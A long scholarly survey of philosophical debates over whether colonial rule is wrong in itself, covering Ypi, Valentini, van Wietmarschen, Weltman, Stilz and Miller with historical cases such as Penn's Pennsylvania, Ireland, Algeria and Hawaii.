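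The two sides also misunderstood each other more than Ypi suggests. Colonists and Lenape spoke in a simplified trading language that worked for discussing furs and weather but poorly for property or sovereignty. Penn complained that the Lenape language lacked moods and tenses, and Spady takes this as a sign that Penn knew only the simplified version. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Native American-Pennsylvania Relations 1681-1753*, Lenape chiefs meant to grant shared use of the land and gain a powerful ally. In return they received trade goods, including guns and alcohol, which Ypi says corrupted negotiations elsewhere.

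Quarrels soon followed. Penn ordered a survey of land that included Lenape planting grounds, and a leader named Ninichican protested that Penn had not paid and would be "his brother no more". Another leader, Tammanend, drove off settlers for the same reason. Penn wrote to his agent that if the Lenape would not punish Tammanend, the colonists must do so. Spady also describes the colonists' plan to try disputes before juries of six planters and six natives. The numbers were equal, but the colonists had chosen the procedure and the Lenape could only take part in it. Trial by jury was an English institution, while the Lenape settled disputes through their kin groups.

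Farther west, native leaders had more to gain. In 1701 the Shawnee, the Conoy and the Conestoga, as colonists now called the Susquehannock, recognized Pennsylvania's authority because they wanted a trading partner and more independence from the Iroquois, who claimed to speak for them. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia also reports that Penn had sold subscriptions to land in the Susquehanna Valley before consulting these three peoples. A deed from 1700 purports to convey the Susquehanna River to him, but the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Deed for the Susquehanna, 1700* says the leaders who signed it probably thought they were granting only the right to use the river.

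Penn compares well with his successors. In 1737 his son Thomas and the colony's chief negotiator, James Logan, produced a deed, probably forged, to as much land as a man could walk in a day and a half. They hired fast runners, who covered more than sixty miles, and claimed over a thousand square miles. But if Penn's dealings are among the best on record, Ypi plays down cultural misunderstanding too quickly. The Pennsylvania case supports a more modest reply to the defender of the colonizers, which is that settlers who did not know what their hosts had agreed to could have asked again when the hosts objected. Penn's instructions about Tammanend show that he chose punishment instead.

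### The two marriages

In the cases so far, the colonized people had a government worth keeping, or at least one that nobody had a reason to remove. But a state might deny its people any say, and a more just neighbour might propose to annex it and give everyone an equal vote. Equality and reciprocity would then seem to favour the annexation.

Ypi answers with a story about a woman whose parents forced her into a marriage. Her husband drinks, hardly listens to her and rules the house harshly. The parents admit their mistake and arrange to end the marriage, but then force her to marry a richer, more handsome and better regarded man. Ypi grants that the second husband is better, but thinks the second marriage is wrong for the same reason as the first, because the woman again has no say in whom she marries or how they will live together. Likewise, people whose own rulers ignore them still have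 no voice if a foreign state annexes them without listening to them either. The argument does not depend on distance or race, so it also condemns seizing territory from a neighbour, which prompts Renzo's objection about Crimea.

The analogy works best if nobody has asked the unjust state's subjects what they want. The bride is one person who either agrees or does not, but a country may contain rulers who oppose annexation and subjects who would welcome it. If the subjects voted for it freely, they would be more like a woman choosing her second husband. Ypi requires consent but does not say clearly whose consent counts when rulers and subjects disagree, and Valentini's main objection starts from that ambiguity.

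On the question of how to bring about a fair association, Ypi says "we might concede" that better principles of government could offset the wrong of imposing them by annexation. She does not claim that they ever have, or say how much better they would have to be. But she maintains that even if some imposition proved necessary, the resulting relationship would be no less colonial in how its rules were made, and "therefore no less wrong".

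An annexation that freed thousands of prisoners might therefore be defensible overall, just as jumping a queue to get help for a bleeding child might be. The annexed people would still have a complaint, because they were entitled to share in the decision.

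## The sceptical reply, 2015 to 2024

Ypi thinks colonizers wrong the colonized by denying them equal terms. Valentini asks whether "the colonized" are individual people or the group they make up. People sometimes talk about a state as shorthand for its members, as when they say Canada speaks English and French. At other times they treat it as an agent that makes decisions, as when they say Canada signed a treaty. Valentini finds both uses in Ypi's article and argues that the account fails on either.

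Her main test case is the imaginary Swedish takeover of Canada, in which Canadians have equal political rights but nobody asked them whether they wanted to join Sweden. Ypi has to say that the takeover wrongs the Canadians, because she objects to imposing even fair terms on a people. But it is hard to find a principle that condemns the Swedes without also condemning governments that do nothing wrong.

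### If each person has to consent

Suppose Sweden takes control of Canadians without their voluntary consent, and this wrongs each of them individually. Valentini thinks a principle requiring such consent rules out far too much. For example, a police officer may order a man who is attacking someone in the street to stop or face arrest. The officer does not wrong the attacker, even though he never consented to the officer's authority.

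A defender of Ypi might say that she is writing about lasting political arrangements, not single acts of coercion. So Valentini imagines a man who would accept only a political system that let him drive as fast as he liked, take what he wanted and injure anyone he chose. His country has fair laws, and the police stop him each time he breaks them. He lives under these laws for years without accepting them, but he still has no legitimate complaint.

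The police examples are not decisive, because the man is breaking fair laws and harming other people, while the Canadians have done nothing to Sweden. The philosopher A. John Simmons, who follows Locke, thinks a state may stop assaults without anyone's consent but usually needs consent to impose its wider system of laws. Valentini replies that Ypi cannot take this position. Simmons believes people can generally fulfil their moral duties without belonging to a state. Ypi follows Kant in thinking that people must form a political association to treat each other justly, which makes it harder to explain why they may refuse to join a fair one.

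Ordinary states pose a bigger problem for the consent principle. Few citizens of Spain or the Netherlands ever agreed to their government, apart from immigrants who chose to become citizens. If Spanish rule in the Americas was wrong because individuals had not consented to it, then the present government of Spain is wronging Spaniards in the same way.

Ypi anticipated this objection and answered that citizens, unlike colonial subjects, are equally subject to the laws and equally able to change them. But Valentini pointed out that men and women can be equally subject to a law that denies women the vote. Citizens of real democracies also don't have equal power to change the law, since the president of the United States has far more than an ordinary American. Ypi told her that any citizen, with some qualifications, can run for president. Valentini replied that people who lack charisma or education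 have much less chance of winning.

Even if we leave officials out and compare ordinary citizens only with each other, money and charisma give some more influence than others. And ordinary citizens have exactly equal power under a totalitarian dictatorship, because none of them has any, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed.

Ypi could relax the standard and require only equal formal rights, such as one vote for each adult. Modern Spain would then pass, and nearly every historical colony would fail. But she would lose her objection to the Swedes, who gave Canadians exactly those rights. This is the most damaging point in this part of Valentini's argument because it does not depend on holding democracies to an unrealistic standard of equality.

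Another possible repair is to ask whether laws "track" the will of the people who live under them. Tracking someone's will is easier than getting their consent. A kind master might correctly guess what his slave wants and let him do it, though the slave would still depend on the master's goodwill. But no democracy passes even this easier test, because majorities regularly outvote minorities.

Valentini accepts that the British government might have wronged the Scots, perhaps even in a distinctively colonial way, if it had refused them the independence referendum of September 2014. But whichever side won, some people in Scotland and in the rest of the United Kingdom would have lived under laws they opposed, and it would be absurd to call them all victims of colonial wrongdoing.

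Perhaps people do not need to agree with the laws, as long as they endorse being members of the state and value making decisions together. In that case, a few Swedish anarchists who reject their membership would be enough to make Sweden guilty of colonial wrongdoing at home. Stilz holds a more developed version of this view and avoids the problem by saying that people have a duty to take part in a minimally just state. Ypi cannot use this reply because she thinks it is wrong to force people into an association even if they have a duty to join it.

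Valentini's remark about Scotland raises a difficulty for her too. Every adult Scot already had a vote in British elections. If refusing a referendum could still have wronged the Scots, then equal individual rights do not satisfy every claim people can make about who governs them. The people of the Gold Coast could likewise have said that votes at Westminster would not satisfy their claim. That claim seems to concern the group, which is the other way to read Ypi's account.

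### If the group has to consent

On this reading, Sweden wrongs Canada itself by taking control of it against its will. The anarchists are no longer a problem, because a state can make a decision without the agreement of every citizen. But the principle now protects tyrannies, because it gives weight to their officials' refusal even when their subjects would welcome the takeover.

Valentini finds little theoretical support for trying to avoid this by denying that a tyranny is a political collective. North Korea is a dictatorship with repugnant policies, but it still seems to be an agent that makes decisions and acts on them.

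Normative individualists hold that a group's will matters only if the group serves its members' legitimate interests. Valentini counts an interest as legitimate only if it is consistent with justice, so the officials' interest in keeping their tyranny has no more weight than a thief's interest in taking his neighbour's car.

Perhaps only groups that treat their own members as equals have a right to refuse a takeover. If equal treatment requires every member's consent, no group qualifies, and even Canada has no right to refuse. If it requires being reasonably just, Canada qualifies, and the Swedes wrong it by taking it over. Valentini lets readers supply their own standard of reasonable justice. But on any standard, a just state could take over an unjust one without committing this wrong, so colonial rule would not always involve it.

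Ypi rejects that conclusion with her story of the two forced marriages. Valentini replies that the complaint again belongs to individual members, which brings back the problem of the ordinary state.

In Valentini's example of tyranny, the subjects want the takeover. She does not discuss the harder case in which most of them hate the tyrant but also oppose the foreign army, because they hope to overthrow him and build a just state of their own. The tyrant's objection still counts for nothing, but theirs is harder to dismiss because their goal is consistent with justice. Valentini says that a takeover that increases justice cannot be wrongful from an individualist standpoint, but her example does not show this for people who have refused the takeover themselves.

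### The false alarm and the broken norm

Valentini concludes that there is probably no procedural wrong distinctive of colonialism, and offers two ways to explain the Swedish case. On one view, a political group matters only because it helps establish just relations among its members. Sweden does this as well as Canada did, so Canadians have lost nothing that matters morally. The feeling that they have lost something is mistaken, and arises because people learned to object to takeovers from real and violent ones.

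Real slave owners were cruel too, but Valentini need not treat objections to a kind slave owner as a false alarm. Even a well-treated slave lacks equal status with his master, whereas the Canadians have equal status with the Swedes. On her view, a colonial subject without a vote has the same complaint as a citizen without a vote in an independent country. Colonial rule is then procedurally wrong when it denies people equal status, but so is any other government that does this.

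Valentini offers another explanation for readers who accept every detail of the example but still think the Swedes have done something wrong. It supposes that individuals can have further legitimate interests in the survival of their political group. She mentions Stilz's proposal that people have an interest in seeing their institutions as their own creation, and adds a proposal about respect.

Valentini suggests that breaking a norm people share is wrong, at least in one respect, if the norm is consistent with justice. Handing a waiter cash is not wrong in itself, but a visitor who tips in Japan shows disrespect because people there share a norm against it. Jumping a queue in Britain is disrespectful for the same reason, and so is ignoring the decisions of the governing body at an Oxford or Cambridge college. Canadians have also accepted their country's procedures for making political decisions,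 so the Swedes disrespect them by taking over without following those procedures, however well they govern afterwards.

The proposal identifies something that individual Canadians lose, so a normative individualist can accept it. But it may not explain how much they lose, because seizing a country seems far more serious than failing to tip a waiter. Valentini could answer that constitutional norms protect something more important than tipping norms do. She would then need to say why it is so important for a people to make its own political decisions, and her answer might explain the wrong without mentioning norms.

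Valentini does not think this proposal saves Ypi's account, because it protects only reasonably just societies. She says that many colonized societies probably were not reasonably just, citing historical work on human sacrifice in precolonial West Africa. She adds that the same was true of the colonizers, and that nothing in her argument makes them morally superior. She argues that real conquests were abhorrent because of their violence, racism and exploitation, but seldom involved the wrong that the Swedes may have committed.

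Her own examples cast doubt on this. Someone who jumps a bread queue in a dictatorship still disrespects the people waiting. If unjust government does not cancel the norm about queues, it is unclear why a king's practice of human sacrifice should cancel a village's fair procedure for settling land disputes. A colonizer who overrides that procedure seems to disrespect the villagers. Valentini might reply that the most important political norms of an unjust society are usually unjust too, because they shut some people out of decisions. That may be true of many colonized societies, but one would have to check each case. Her argument therefore gives more support to denying that colonial rule always involved a special procedural wrong than to her own claim that it "virtually never" did.

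Valentini's article is about whether colonialism is distinctively wrong, but it also bears on whether colonialism is wrong per se. On either of her explanations, there is no procedural wrong that every case of colonial rule must involve. Moore therefore classes her view as one on which colonialism was only contingently unjust, as does Weltman in his 2026 reply to Agrawal and Buchanan. Renzo rejects her conclusion and argues that even benign colonial rule subverts a people's collective agency.

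### A third reading of "the colonized"

The philosopher Han van Wietmarschen thinks Valentini has set up a false dilemma. Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, proposes that the colonizer denies equal and reciprocal terms to "the plurality of people subjected to colonial rule", meaning those people taken together, whether or not they form an agent. Ten people can surround a house, for instance, although no one of them surrounds it and they belong to no organization.

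Van Wietmarschen argues that this view avoids Valentini's objections, and one can see how it might. A lone anarchist's refusal does not show that the Swedish government treats Swedes collectively as inferiors. The officials of a tyranny are not the people they oppress, so the officials' opposition to a takeover does not settle whether the takeover wrongs those people. Canadians could complain that the Swedes decided Canada's future for them, even though each Canadian now has a vote.

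He also accepts that the view raises new questions about the distinctive wrong of colonialism. One difficulty is how to tell what people taken together have accepted. If 60 percent of Canadians welcome the Swedes and 40 percent do not, somebody has to decide whether a majority is enough and whose votes to count. People in Quebec might want a separate count, and the Swedes might propose a joint one. Institutions usually settle such questions, but if the answer depends on Canada's existing institutions, the plurality begins to look like an organized group again.

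### Weltman's case for contingency

In *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, Weltman (2024) finds Valentini's arguments convincing but offers a separate criticism of Ypi. He wants to defend cosmopolitanism, the view that moral concern and duties do not stop at borders. This view can seem to permit colonial rule. If everyone has the same rights, a foreign state might claim authority to protect them wherever local rulers do not. If borders should be open, settlers might move to a country in large enough numbers to take it over by voting. Many cosmopolitans add a right to self-determination, or something like it, to block these conclusions.

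Weltman thinks colonial rule could be justified in principle. On his view, which he calls cosmopolitan instrumentalism, when colonial rule is wrong, it is wrong because of its results, and those results should be judged by a theory of global justice.

Real empires were clearly unjust under such theories. Charles Beitz's theory requires rich countries to share resources with poor ones, while colonial powers typically moved wealth in the opposite direction. Gillian Brock argues that everyone should have the opportunity to meet their needs, and colonial rule destroyed that opportunity for many people. Weltman says that no actual colonial project has satisfied any cosmopolitan theory of justice.

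Ypi objects that colonizers impose a political association and run it unequally. Weltman argues that colonizers must do the first but need not do the second. When the United States took over Hawaii, it could have immediately made it a state and its people citizens. To condemn even that takeover, Ypi has to object to the forcing itself, just as the bride in her story objects to being forced to marry and not to any fault in her second husband. He concludes that the ideal of equal and reciprocal association does not explain what was wrong with the takeover, and that the real objection is that it violates a group's right to political self-determination.

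Ypi could reply that forcing terms on people already treats them as unequal. Weltman asks why, since ordinary states also impose laws on people who never agreed to them. He thinks she needs to appeal to the right to self-determination to explain the difference.

He then argues that cosmopolitans cannot accept a right strong enough to forbid all colonial rule. A people with such a right could close its borders to most immigrants and refuse to share its wealth with poor countries. A rich region could secede to avoid paying taxes. Quebec could leave Canada even though the First Nations tend to oppose this because they fear they would fare worse. A defender of the right could only advise them to secede from Quebec, with even fewer resources, or to leave their homeland.

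These are serious objections to a right to self-determination that always prevails. But colonial rule can be wrong in itself even if the objection to it is sometimes outweighed. A cosmopolitan could hold that Quebec's wish to govern itself always matters, but that the interests of the First Nations or of poor taxpayers can matter more. Weltman acknowledges that he has not examined every theory of self-determination, and his examples do not seem to rule out a more limited right of this kind.

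Weltman also gives cases in which colonial rule might be acceptable. In one, a famine drives a group of Afghans to claim part of Colorado, where they grow food and set up a peaceful democratic government that respects everyone's rights. In another, climate change makes a former British colony uninhabitable, and its citizens peacefully seize the Isle of Wight after Britain refuses to admit them. In a third, the United States becomes a dictatorship and commits genocide, and an international coalition intervenes to stop it.

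All three cases are emergencies, and an emergency can justify an act without removing every objection to it. The starving Afghans clearly need land to farm, but it is less clear that they need to govern the Coloradans who already live there. Ypi would let them use the land, as a lost climber may use a cabin, but not found a government on it. The genocide case is harder for her, because stopping the killing might require taking control of the state. Even there, one can support the intervention and still think the coalition owes Americans an early return to self-government.

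### Countries that colonialism created

*Colonialism Is Per Se Wrong Only If Colonialism Is Not Per Se Wrong* (2024), also by Weltman, starts from the fact that many of today's states exist because of past colonialism. Most people believe it would be wrong to colonize these states now, because they have a right to self-determination. If they do, some process must be able to turn a colonial state into a rightful one. Weltman infers that there is a way to colonize that is not wrongful.

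The philosopher Cara Nine tried to strengthen Ypi's account by giving moral weight to existing political associations. Weltman replied in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine* by asking why it would be wrong for Germany to colonize Guatemala today. If the reason is the value of Guatemala's existing political community, the difficulty is that this community grew out of the Spanish conquest. One possible answer is that the old injustice has been superseded, meaning that later changes have made the present arrangement just. Another is that only communities that have put right their past injustices deserve protection, but that could leave many former colonies open to new colonizers. Weltman thinks his own view does better because it condemns a new colonization of Brazil for what it would do to people now, whether or not Brazil has put right its past injustices.

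The existence of rightful postcolonial states does not show that anyone could rightly have colonized their territory. A boy raised by kidnappers in another town may grow up with a home and friends there, and have a claim to stay. His claim does not make the kidnapping permissible, even if the kidnappers always meant to give him a good life. Similarly, Guatemalans can have a right to govern themselves now even though Spain had no right to conquer their ancestors. But this reply requires a theory of how a wrongly founded state becomes rightful, and Weltman is right that the per se view is incomplete without one.

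### What Weltman gives up

Weltman accepts that he cannot object in principle to a bloodless and beneficial annexation, such as Canada annexing the United States and bringing it universal health care, better gun laws and maple syrup. He quotes Moore's complaint that such a view cannot explain "our deep intuition that colonial rule invariably wrongs those subjected to it". Moore regards the injustice of colonial rule, like that of slavery, as a fixed point from which people build their moral theories.

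Weltman replies that people condemn colonial rule so firmly because of what actual empires did. Once a philosopher removes all the crimes from an example, no one should be surprised if what remains is harmless. He also worries that looking for a deeper wrong makes the colonizers' racism, greed and brutality seem secondary. That worry is exaggerated, since Ypi herself says that brutality accounts for most of the wrong.

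Weltman finds a precedent for his view in the Indian National Congress's 1930 declaration of *Purna Swaraj*, or complete self-rule, which lists the economic damage, restrictions on expression and association, and miseducation that British rule had brought. But the passage he quotes also states that the British had "deprived the Indian people of their freedom", and it puts this before the exploitation and ruin. Congress may have meant civil liberties that a better foreign government could have restored. It still demanded complete independence, and Weltman can support that demand only because independence promised more justice than British rule did. If Britain had convincingly ended the abuses and governed India as justly as Indians would have governed themselves, then on his view Congress would have had no right to ask the British to leave.

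## Authorship and affirmation: Stilz's account, 2015 to 2019

Unlike Weltman, Stilz thinks a people can object to foreign rule even if it is as just as their own government would be. She argues people have two kinds of interest in their political institutions. As "takers" they want the benefits of good government, such as safety and fair courts, and as "makers" they want to create their institutions and decide together how to run them. A foreign government could give people everything they want as takers without letting them take part in creating or running their institutions.

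Stilz illustrates this second interest with an example from her own university. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she wants them to keep making the decision together. If the dean overruled them, she would feel disrespected, even if the dean appointed her preferred candidate.

### An empire with equal votes

Stilz arrives at this idea by asking what two simpler theories leave out. Buchanan's 2004 theory bases the objection to colonial rule on violations of basic rights, so it gives no reason to object to an empire that has stopped violating them.

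Plamenatz objected instead that colonial subjects had no vote. A common argument for this democratic theory is that denying people the vote treats them as inferiors whose opinions do not count. Stilz tests the theory with an imaginary case. In 2011 rebels with Western air support overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, the dictator of Libya. Suppose that France had overthrown him itself, annexed the country, governed it justly and given Libyans the same rights as French citizens.

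Libya is a harder test than Valentini's example of Canada. The Canadians would lose a decent state, but the Libyans lived under a dictator, and annexation would give them votes they never had. Stilz believes that they would still have a claim to govern themselves, and that the value of equal votes cannot explain this claim.

A democrat might object that nobody voted on the annexation. So Stilz adds a referendum across France and Libya together, which passes with a majority made up almost entirely of French voters. Every Libyan has now had an equal vote. If the annexation still seems wrong because Libya should have voted separately, that is a claim Libyans have as a group, since an individual's right to vote does not settle who the other voters should be. Libyans also cannot complain much about having less influence. One vote among 72 million is worth less than one among 6 million, but a single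 voter almost never decides an election in either case.

In a later essay, *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz moves the example to Germany in 1945 and imagines the United States annexing the zone it occupies after a joint referendum in which Americans vastly outnumber Germans. The occupation is plainly just, so the objection has to be to the annexation. Weltman could still deny that anything is wrong in either case, so it matters whether history contains anything similar.

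Ireland comes close. It elected members of the British parliament from the union of 1801 until independence in 1922. Miller writes in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* that Ireland had 105 of the 707 seats in 1918, which was more than its share, since it had only about a tenth of the population. He points out that any region of England was also in a minority. British policies had been severely unjust in the nineteenth century, when they contributed to mass starvation, but he doubts that Irish republicans in 1916 could have shown that Britain was still persistently violating their human rights. Neither bad government nor a lack of votes easily explains why so many people thought Irish independence was just.

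French Algeria, Stilz's other example, is weaker evidence. She says that France gave all adult Algerians full citizenship and the vote in the 1950s. But until 1958 Europeans and Muslims voted in separate electorates, and about a million Europeans had as many seats in the Algerian Assembly as more than eight million Muslims. Muslims gained equal votes only in the fourth year of a war of independence in which French soldiers tortured prisoners. A defender of the democratic theory can fairly say that Algerians never had a chance to live as equal citizens in peacetime.

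### The state as something people do together

To explain what the Libyans and the Irish lacked, Stilz starts from the fact that a state depends on ordinary people. Officials' orders have little effect unless people obey the law, pay their taxes and cooperate with judges and the police. Even property depends on this cooperation. A field belongs to a farmer because other citizens generally treat it as hers.

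Stilz follows the philosopher Christopher Kutz in calling this joint action. In joint action, each person does a part because they are all doing something together. They are also aware of one another's intentions, and those intentions fit together well enough for them to pursue a common goal. Four friends carrying a sofa downstairs is a simple example. Paying tax is a much larger one, since it would make little sense if nobody else did it. A taxpayer may dislike many of the government's policies and still intend to play her part in keeping up a common system of law. Stilz thinks something similar supports any widely endorsed political order, including those that look nothing like a modern Western state.

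Colonial governments depended on cooperation too. Lugard could not have governed northern Nigeria without emirs, clerks and taxpayers. But people often cooperate because they fear what will happen if they refuse, so cooperation alone does not make them makers. Stilz therefore sets two conditions:

- **Minimal justice:** the state protects its members' security, subsistence and basic freedoms of conscience, speech and association.
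- **Affirmation:** most citizens freely endorse the political cooperation that sustains their institutions.

The conditions come from Hegel's idea that people are free when institutions protect their liberty and they experience those institutions as an expression of themselves. Stilz requires minimal justice as well as affirmation because affirmation counts only if it is free. Minimal justice alone is not enough, since it would allow France to keep Libya.

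Stilz does not require democracy. In her later essay, she argues that a people could freely agree to defer to a wise monarch, provided that it could withdraw its authorization. This condition also helps with Valentini's example of a people that accepts a foreign governor and then has no further say. Such a people is not governing itself, because it cannot change its mind. If it could dismiss the governor whenever it liked, it would be odd to call it a colony.

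Stilz gives two reasons for valuing affirmation. The first is practical, since a government without it has to use more force. Even Irish people who preferred British rule would have benefited from an end to unrest. Second, people who willingly sustain an institution can see it as their own creation, which gives it a value for them that an equally good replacement would lack. Chan (2024), in *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, objects that valuing affirmation for its own sake risks treating immoral acts as valuable. Gang members, for instance, may wholeheartedly affirm their robberies. Stilz can answer that affirmation has this value only where a relationship protects everyone's basic rights, which rules out the gang. But she then needs to explain why affirmation adds anything once those rights are safe.

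In *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation*, Li (2024) argues that if a state could justify its rule simply by providing benefits, it could seize territory unjustly and then whitewash the seizure by governing well. Li holds that the annexation wrongs the people who live there, and that only their own response can show that the state has put this right.

### People who do not care who rules them

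Albert Einstein reportedly thought of loyalty to his state as a practical arrangement, "somewhat like the relationship with a life insurance company". If another country had annexed his and governed it equally well, he would have lost nothing he valued. Stilz compares him to a tourist in Brazil. The tourist needs some system of law, but if Argentina annexed Brazil, she could obey Argentine law instead. A Brazilian who values what Brazilians have built together would not find the two legal systems interchangeable.

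Perhaps most people are more like Einstein than like this Brazilian, since many do not vote or follow politics. Stilz replies that people can value a joint project without being active in it. She skips college-wide faculty meetings and cannot name all the deans, but she would be upset if her university merged with another, even if her job stayed the same. An annexation might likewise show how much people care about a state they normally ignore.

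Stilz treats this as an empirical question. If most people thought like Einstein, a benevolent annexation would cause little outcry. She accepts that objections to continued imperial rule would then be much weaker, as long as the rulers made any reforms that justice and democracy required.

This concession limits Stilz's account, because a per se account has to identify a wrong in every case of colonial rule, and a people that did not mind who governed it would lose little or nothing as a maker. The resistance that colonial powers met suggests that such peoples were rare, but a wrong that depends on how people feel does not follow from the nature of colonial rule alone. Stilz's account explains why Libyans who wanted their own state could object to the French, but it gives them weaker grounds to object if they were indifferent.

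### Hawaii and the wife of a former alcoholic

If alienation can make a fair government objectionable, affirmation should be able to make up for a bad beginning. Stilz gives Hawaii as an example. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893 and imprisoned the queen, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. She thinks there was initially a case for restoring the monarchy, and a nationalist movement argued for it in the early 1900s. But the planters later lost their power, discrimination against Hawaiians gradually declined, and 93 percent of the population voted for statehood (in 1954, by her account). She concludes that any reason to restore Hawaiian independence had lapsed.

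The vote actually took place in June 1959, and it is weaker evidence than she suggests. Voters could choose between immediate statehood and remaining an American territory, but they could not choose independence. Native Hawaiians were also a minority by then, largely because so many people had immigrated to work on the plantations. The result shows that a large majority preferred statehood to remaining a territory, but not that the people whose monarchy the planters overthrew had come to affirm American rule.

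Stilz thinks that other peoples remain alienated even after their government becomes just, often for good reason. She compares them to a woman whose husband used to be an alcoholic. He is now sober and loving, regrets what he did and has tried to build a better marriage. His wife may still reasonably want to leave because she cannot forget their history. Unlike the bride in Ypi's analogy, who objects to how her marriage began, she objects to staying married.

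Stilz calls such cases warranted failures of affirmation and counts Ireland, Algeria and the indigenous peoples of the United States among them. A group in this position has a strong claim to a new political unit if it has long been unable to affirm the state, already has representative organizations that its members can affirm more willingly, and can build minimally just institutions. Such an organization can be a national liberation movement, so a people need not have had its own state before.

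In a simple failure, a group is alienated although its history with the state is reasonably good. Stilz places Scotland and Quebec in this category. She compares such a group to a man whose family has treated him well but who no longer shares its goals. He still owes support to his children, though it may be better to let him go. These groups have a weaker claim, and a state may ask them to bear more of the cost of leaving or to accept self-government within a federation.

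The difference between Ireland and Scotland is therefore one of degree. Stilz accepts this and argues that anyone who strongly supports decolonization also has reason to support self-determination for alienated minorities. But this means she has not found a wrong distinctive to colonial rule. A badly alienated province of an ordinary state can have the same complaint as a colony, even if the colony's complaint usually has more history behind it.

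### When foreign rule may continue

Suppose a colonial power protects everyone's basic rights, but few of its subjects affirm its rule. If it leaves, one part of the population will take over and oppress the rest. Stilz thinks minimal justice should come first in such a case. People under the new regime could not freely form or express opinions about it, so the colonizer's departure would not give them self-determination.

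She concludes that foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate while a people develops the ability to run minimally just institutions. The colonizer must not decide whether its subjects are ready, and letting it do so was the weak point of Mill's theory. Ideally an impartial international institution would judge their readiness and administer the territory. It could hand over power in stages, starting with local government, as the new institutions proved themselves. If past exploitation is the reason a people is unprepared, its former rulers may owe it material help.

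This position is closer to the League of Nations' mandates than to the UN declaration of 1960, which rejected lack of preparation as a pretext for delaying independence. It also fits poorly with the rest of her account. In her example, the subjects are not makers under either government, and the colonizer has the better claim only because it treats them better as takers.

Stilz has a good reply to colonial powers that might want to use this exception. In 1958, a year after Ghana became independent, its parliament passed a law that allowed the government to imprison opponents without trial. But the British had earlier imprisoned Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first prime minister, for his part in a campaign of strikes and boycotts. A colonizer that suppresses dissent does not meet the standard of minimal justice either, so it cannot fault its successor for falling short. Colonial powers would seldom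 have qualified for the exception. The harder problem is finding an impartial judge, because former colonial administrators often sat on the League's own commission.

### What *Territorial Sovereignty* changed

Stilz's 2015 article largely left open what entitles people to the particular place where they want to govern themselves, and which residents' affirmation should count. Her book *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) addresses both questions by adding a right of occupancy. She explained this to Morales-Gálvez in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (2021) as an individual's right to live permanently in a place and use it for social, cultural and economic life. People build their plans around particular places, so removing them destroys much of what they have built. The right covers any occupant who is not there unjustly, and it does not depend on an unbroken chain of lawful owners.

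In the book, a state has the right to rule a territory only if it provides basic justice and represents the "shared political will" of a significant majority of the rightful occupants. People share a political will when they intend to associate politically and support common institutions, even if they disagree about particular laws. The French government in Libya might pass good laws, but it would not represent any such will among Libyans.

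When Stilz explained the value of self-determination in 2015, she emphasized that citizens create their institutions. In her book she puts more weight on whether the institutions reflect citizens' convictions about how they should be governed, so that the state does not confront them as a hostile or alien power. This makes it easier to include people who accept their institutions but have contributed little to them.

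In the book, Stilz also asks more of existing states. A persistently alienated minority that can organize itself on a territory, such as an indigenous people, has a claim to govern itself there. If a state keeps refusing without good reason, Stilz thinks other countries should penalize it, for example by denying it membership of international organizations. On this view, if enough Native Hawaiians remained alienated from the United States, they could claim autonomy within it, rather than having to choose between restoring the monarchy and accepting the result of 1959.

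### Dissenters and loyal subjects

Every territory contains people who reject its government, such as the Swedish anarchists in Valentini's objection. Stilz replies that people have a duty to support some minimally just state. She adds that a state cannot enforce property rights or transport policy house by house, so scattered anarchists or socialists have to compromise with their neighbours. In her later essay, she adds that people alienated only because they hold gravely unjust political values have no claim either. An example would be a settler who could not bear to live as the equal of Algerians.

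Concentrated minorities are harder for Stilz's account to handle. Most Protestants in the north-east of Ireland wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and they were numerous enough to organize a territory of their own. Stilz told Morales-Gálvez that when a bare majority wants independence and a substantial group does not, a federal arrangement is usually fairer to both. That view might have favoured Irish self-government within the United Kingdom, although she uses Ireland as an example of just independence. She can reply that past injustice strengthens the case for secession, and that the Irish majority was much larger than a bare one. But then past injustice would provide much of the justification that she attributes to affirmation.

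The philosopher Michael Blake questioned whether Stilz is consistent about when people's actual wills matter. In *Reply to My Critics*, Stilz (2021) answered that she gives weight only to the wills of those she calls "cooperators", because they have claims against alien rule. This also lets her treat annexation differently from immigration, since immigrants rarely threaten to rule anyone.

A ruler can also try to produce the affirmation it needs. Colonial governments ran schools and newspapers, and could use them to teach loyalty. Stilz gives no weight to endorsement that comes from fear or indoctrination, and she relies on freedom of speech and association to keep people's judgments their own. These conditions rule out a regime that censors its critics, but not a colonizer that allows free debate, governs well for sixty years and wins over the grandchildren of those it conquered.

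Stilz has to accept that such a colonizer eventually becomes legitimate. This seems right if the grandchildren sincerely affirm their government after hearing the arguments against it, since it would be strange to break up their state on behalf of the dead. But Stilz's theory can still condemn the early decades, because the colonizer wronged the first generation by ruling them when they did not affirm its rule, and it gambled that their descendants would.

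### Miller's dilemma

Miller, a political theorist at Oxford who defends nationalism, argues that theories like Stilz's cannot explain what is wrong with a colonial power that respects rights. He calls them neo-Kantian because they start from Kant's view that people who cannot avoid living side by side must accept a common state. That state settles their property disputes, and Kant did not think it needed their consent. But a colonial government can settle disputes too, so anyone who objects to it has to explain why the colonized are a separate people with a claim to their own state.

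Miller asks, for example, what made Mozambique more than a district of Portugal. Distance over water is not enough, since Athens governs Crete. If the theory appeals to Mozambicans' different culture, it becomes a kind of nationalism, which neo-Kantians want to avoid. It could appeal instead to their refusal to accept Portuguese rule, but then it becomes voluntarism, the view that political authority depends on the will of those subject to it, and any discontented group with enough territory could secede.

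Miller thinks that Stilz has replaced one problem with another. In earlier work, she held that states create peoples by getting their members to cooperate over time. This explains why the United States may not annex Canada, but it favours groups that already have states. Her 2015 account removes that bias by relying on affirmation, which Miller thinks makes it voluntarist. He quotes her reply that people have a duty to submit to some reasonably just state but perhaps not to "this particular coercer". To Miller, this abandons Kant and risks the breakup of states.

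Stilz's departure from Kant matters only to people who want a Kantian theory. The danger of fragmentation is more serious, but her conditions reduce it. She told Morales-Gálvez that secession should require a clear proposal, a particularly high turnout, and either a supermajority or repeated majorities. She also rejects a right to unilateral secession in international law, and would override a group's claim if granting it would lead to civil war. A group briefly angry about its taxes could not meet these conditions.

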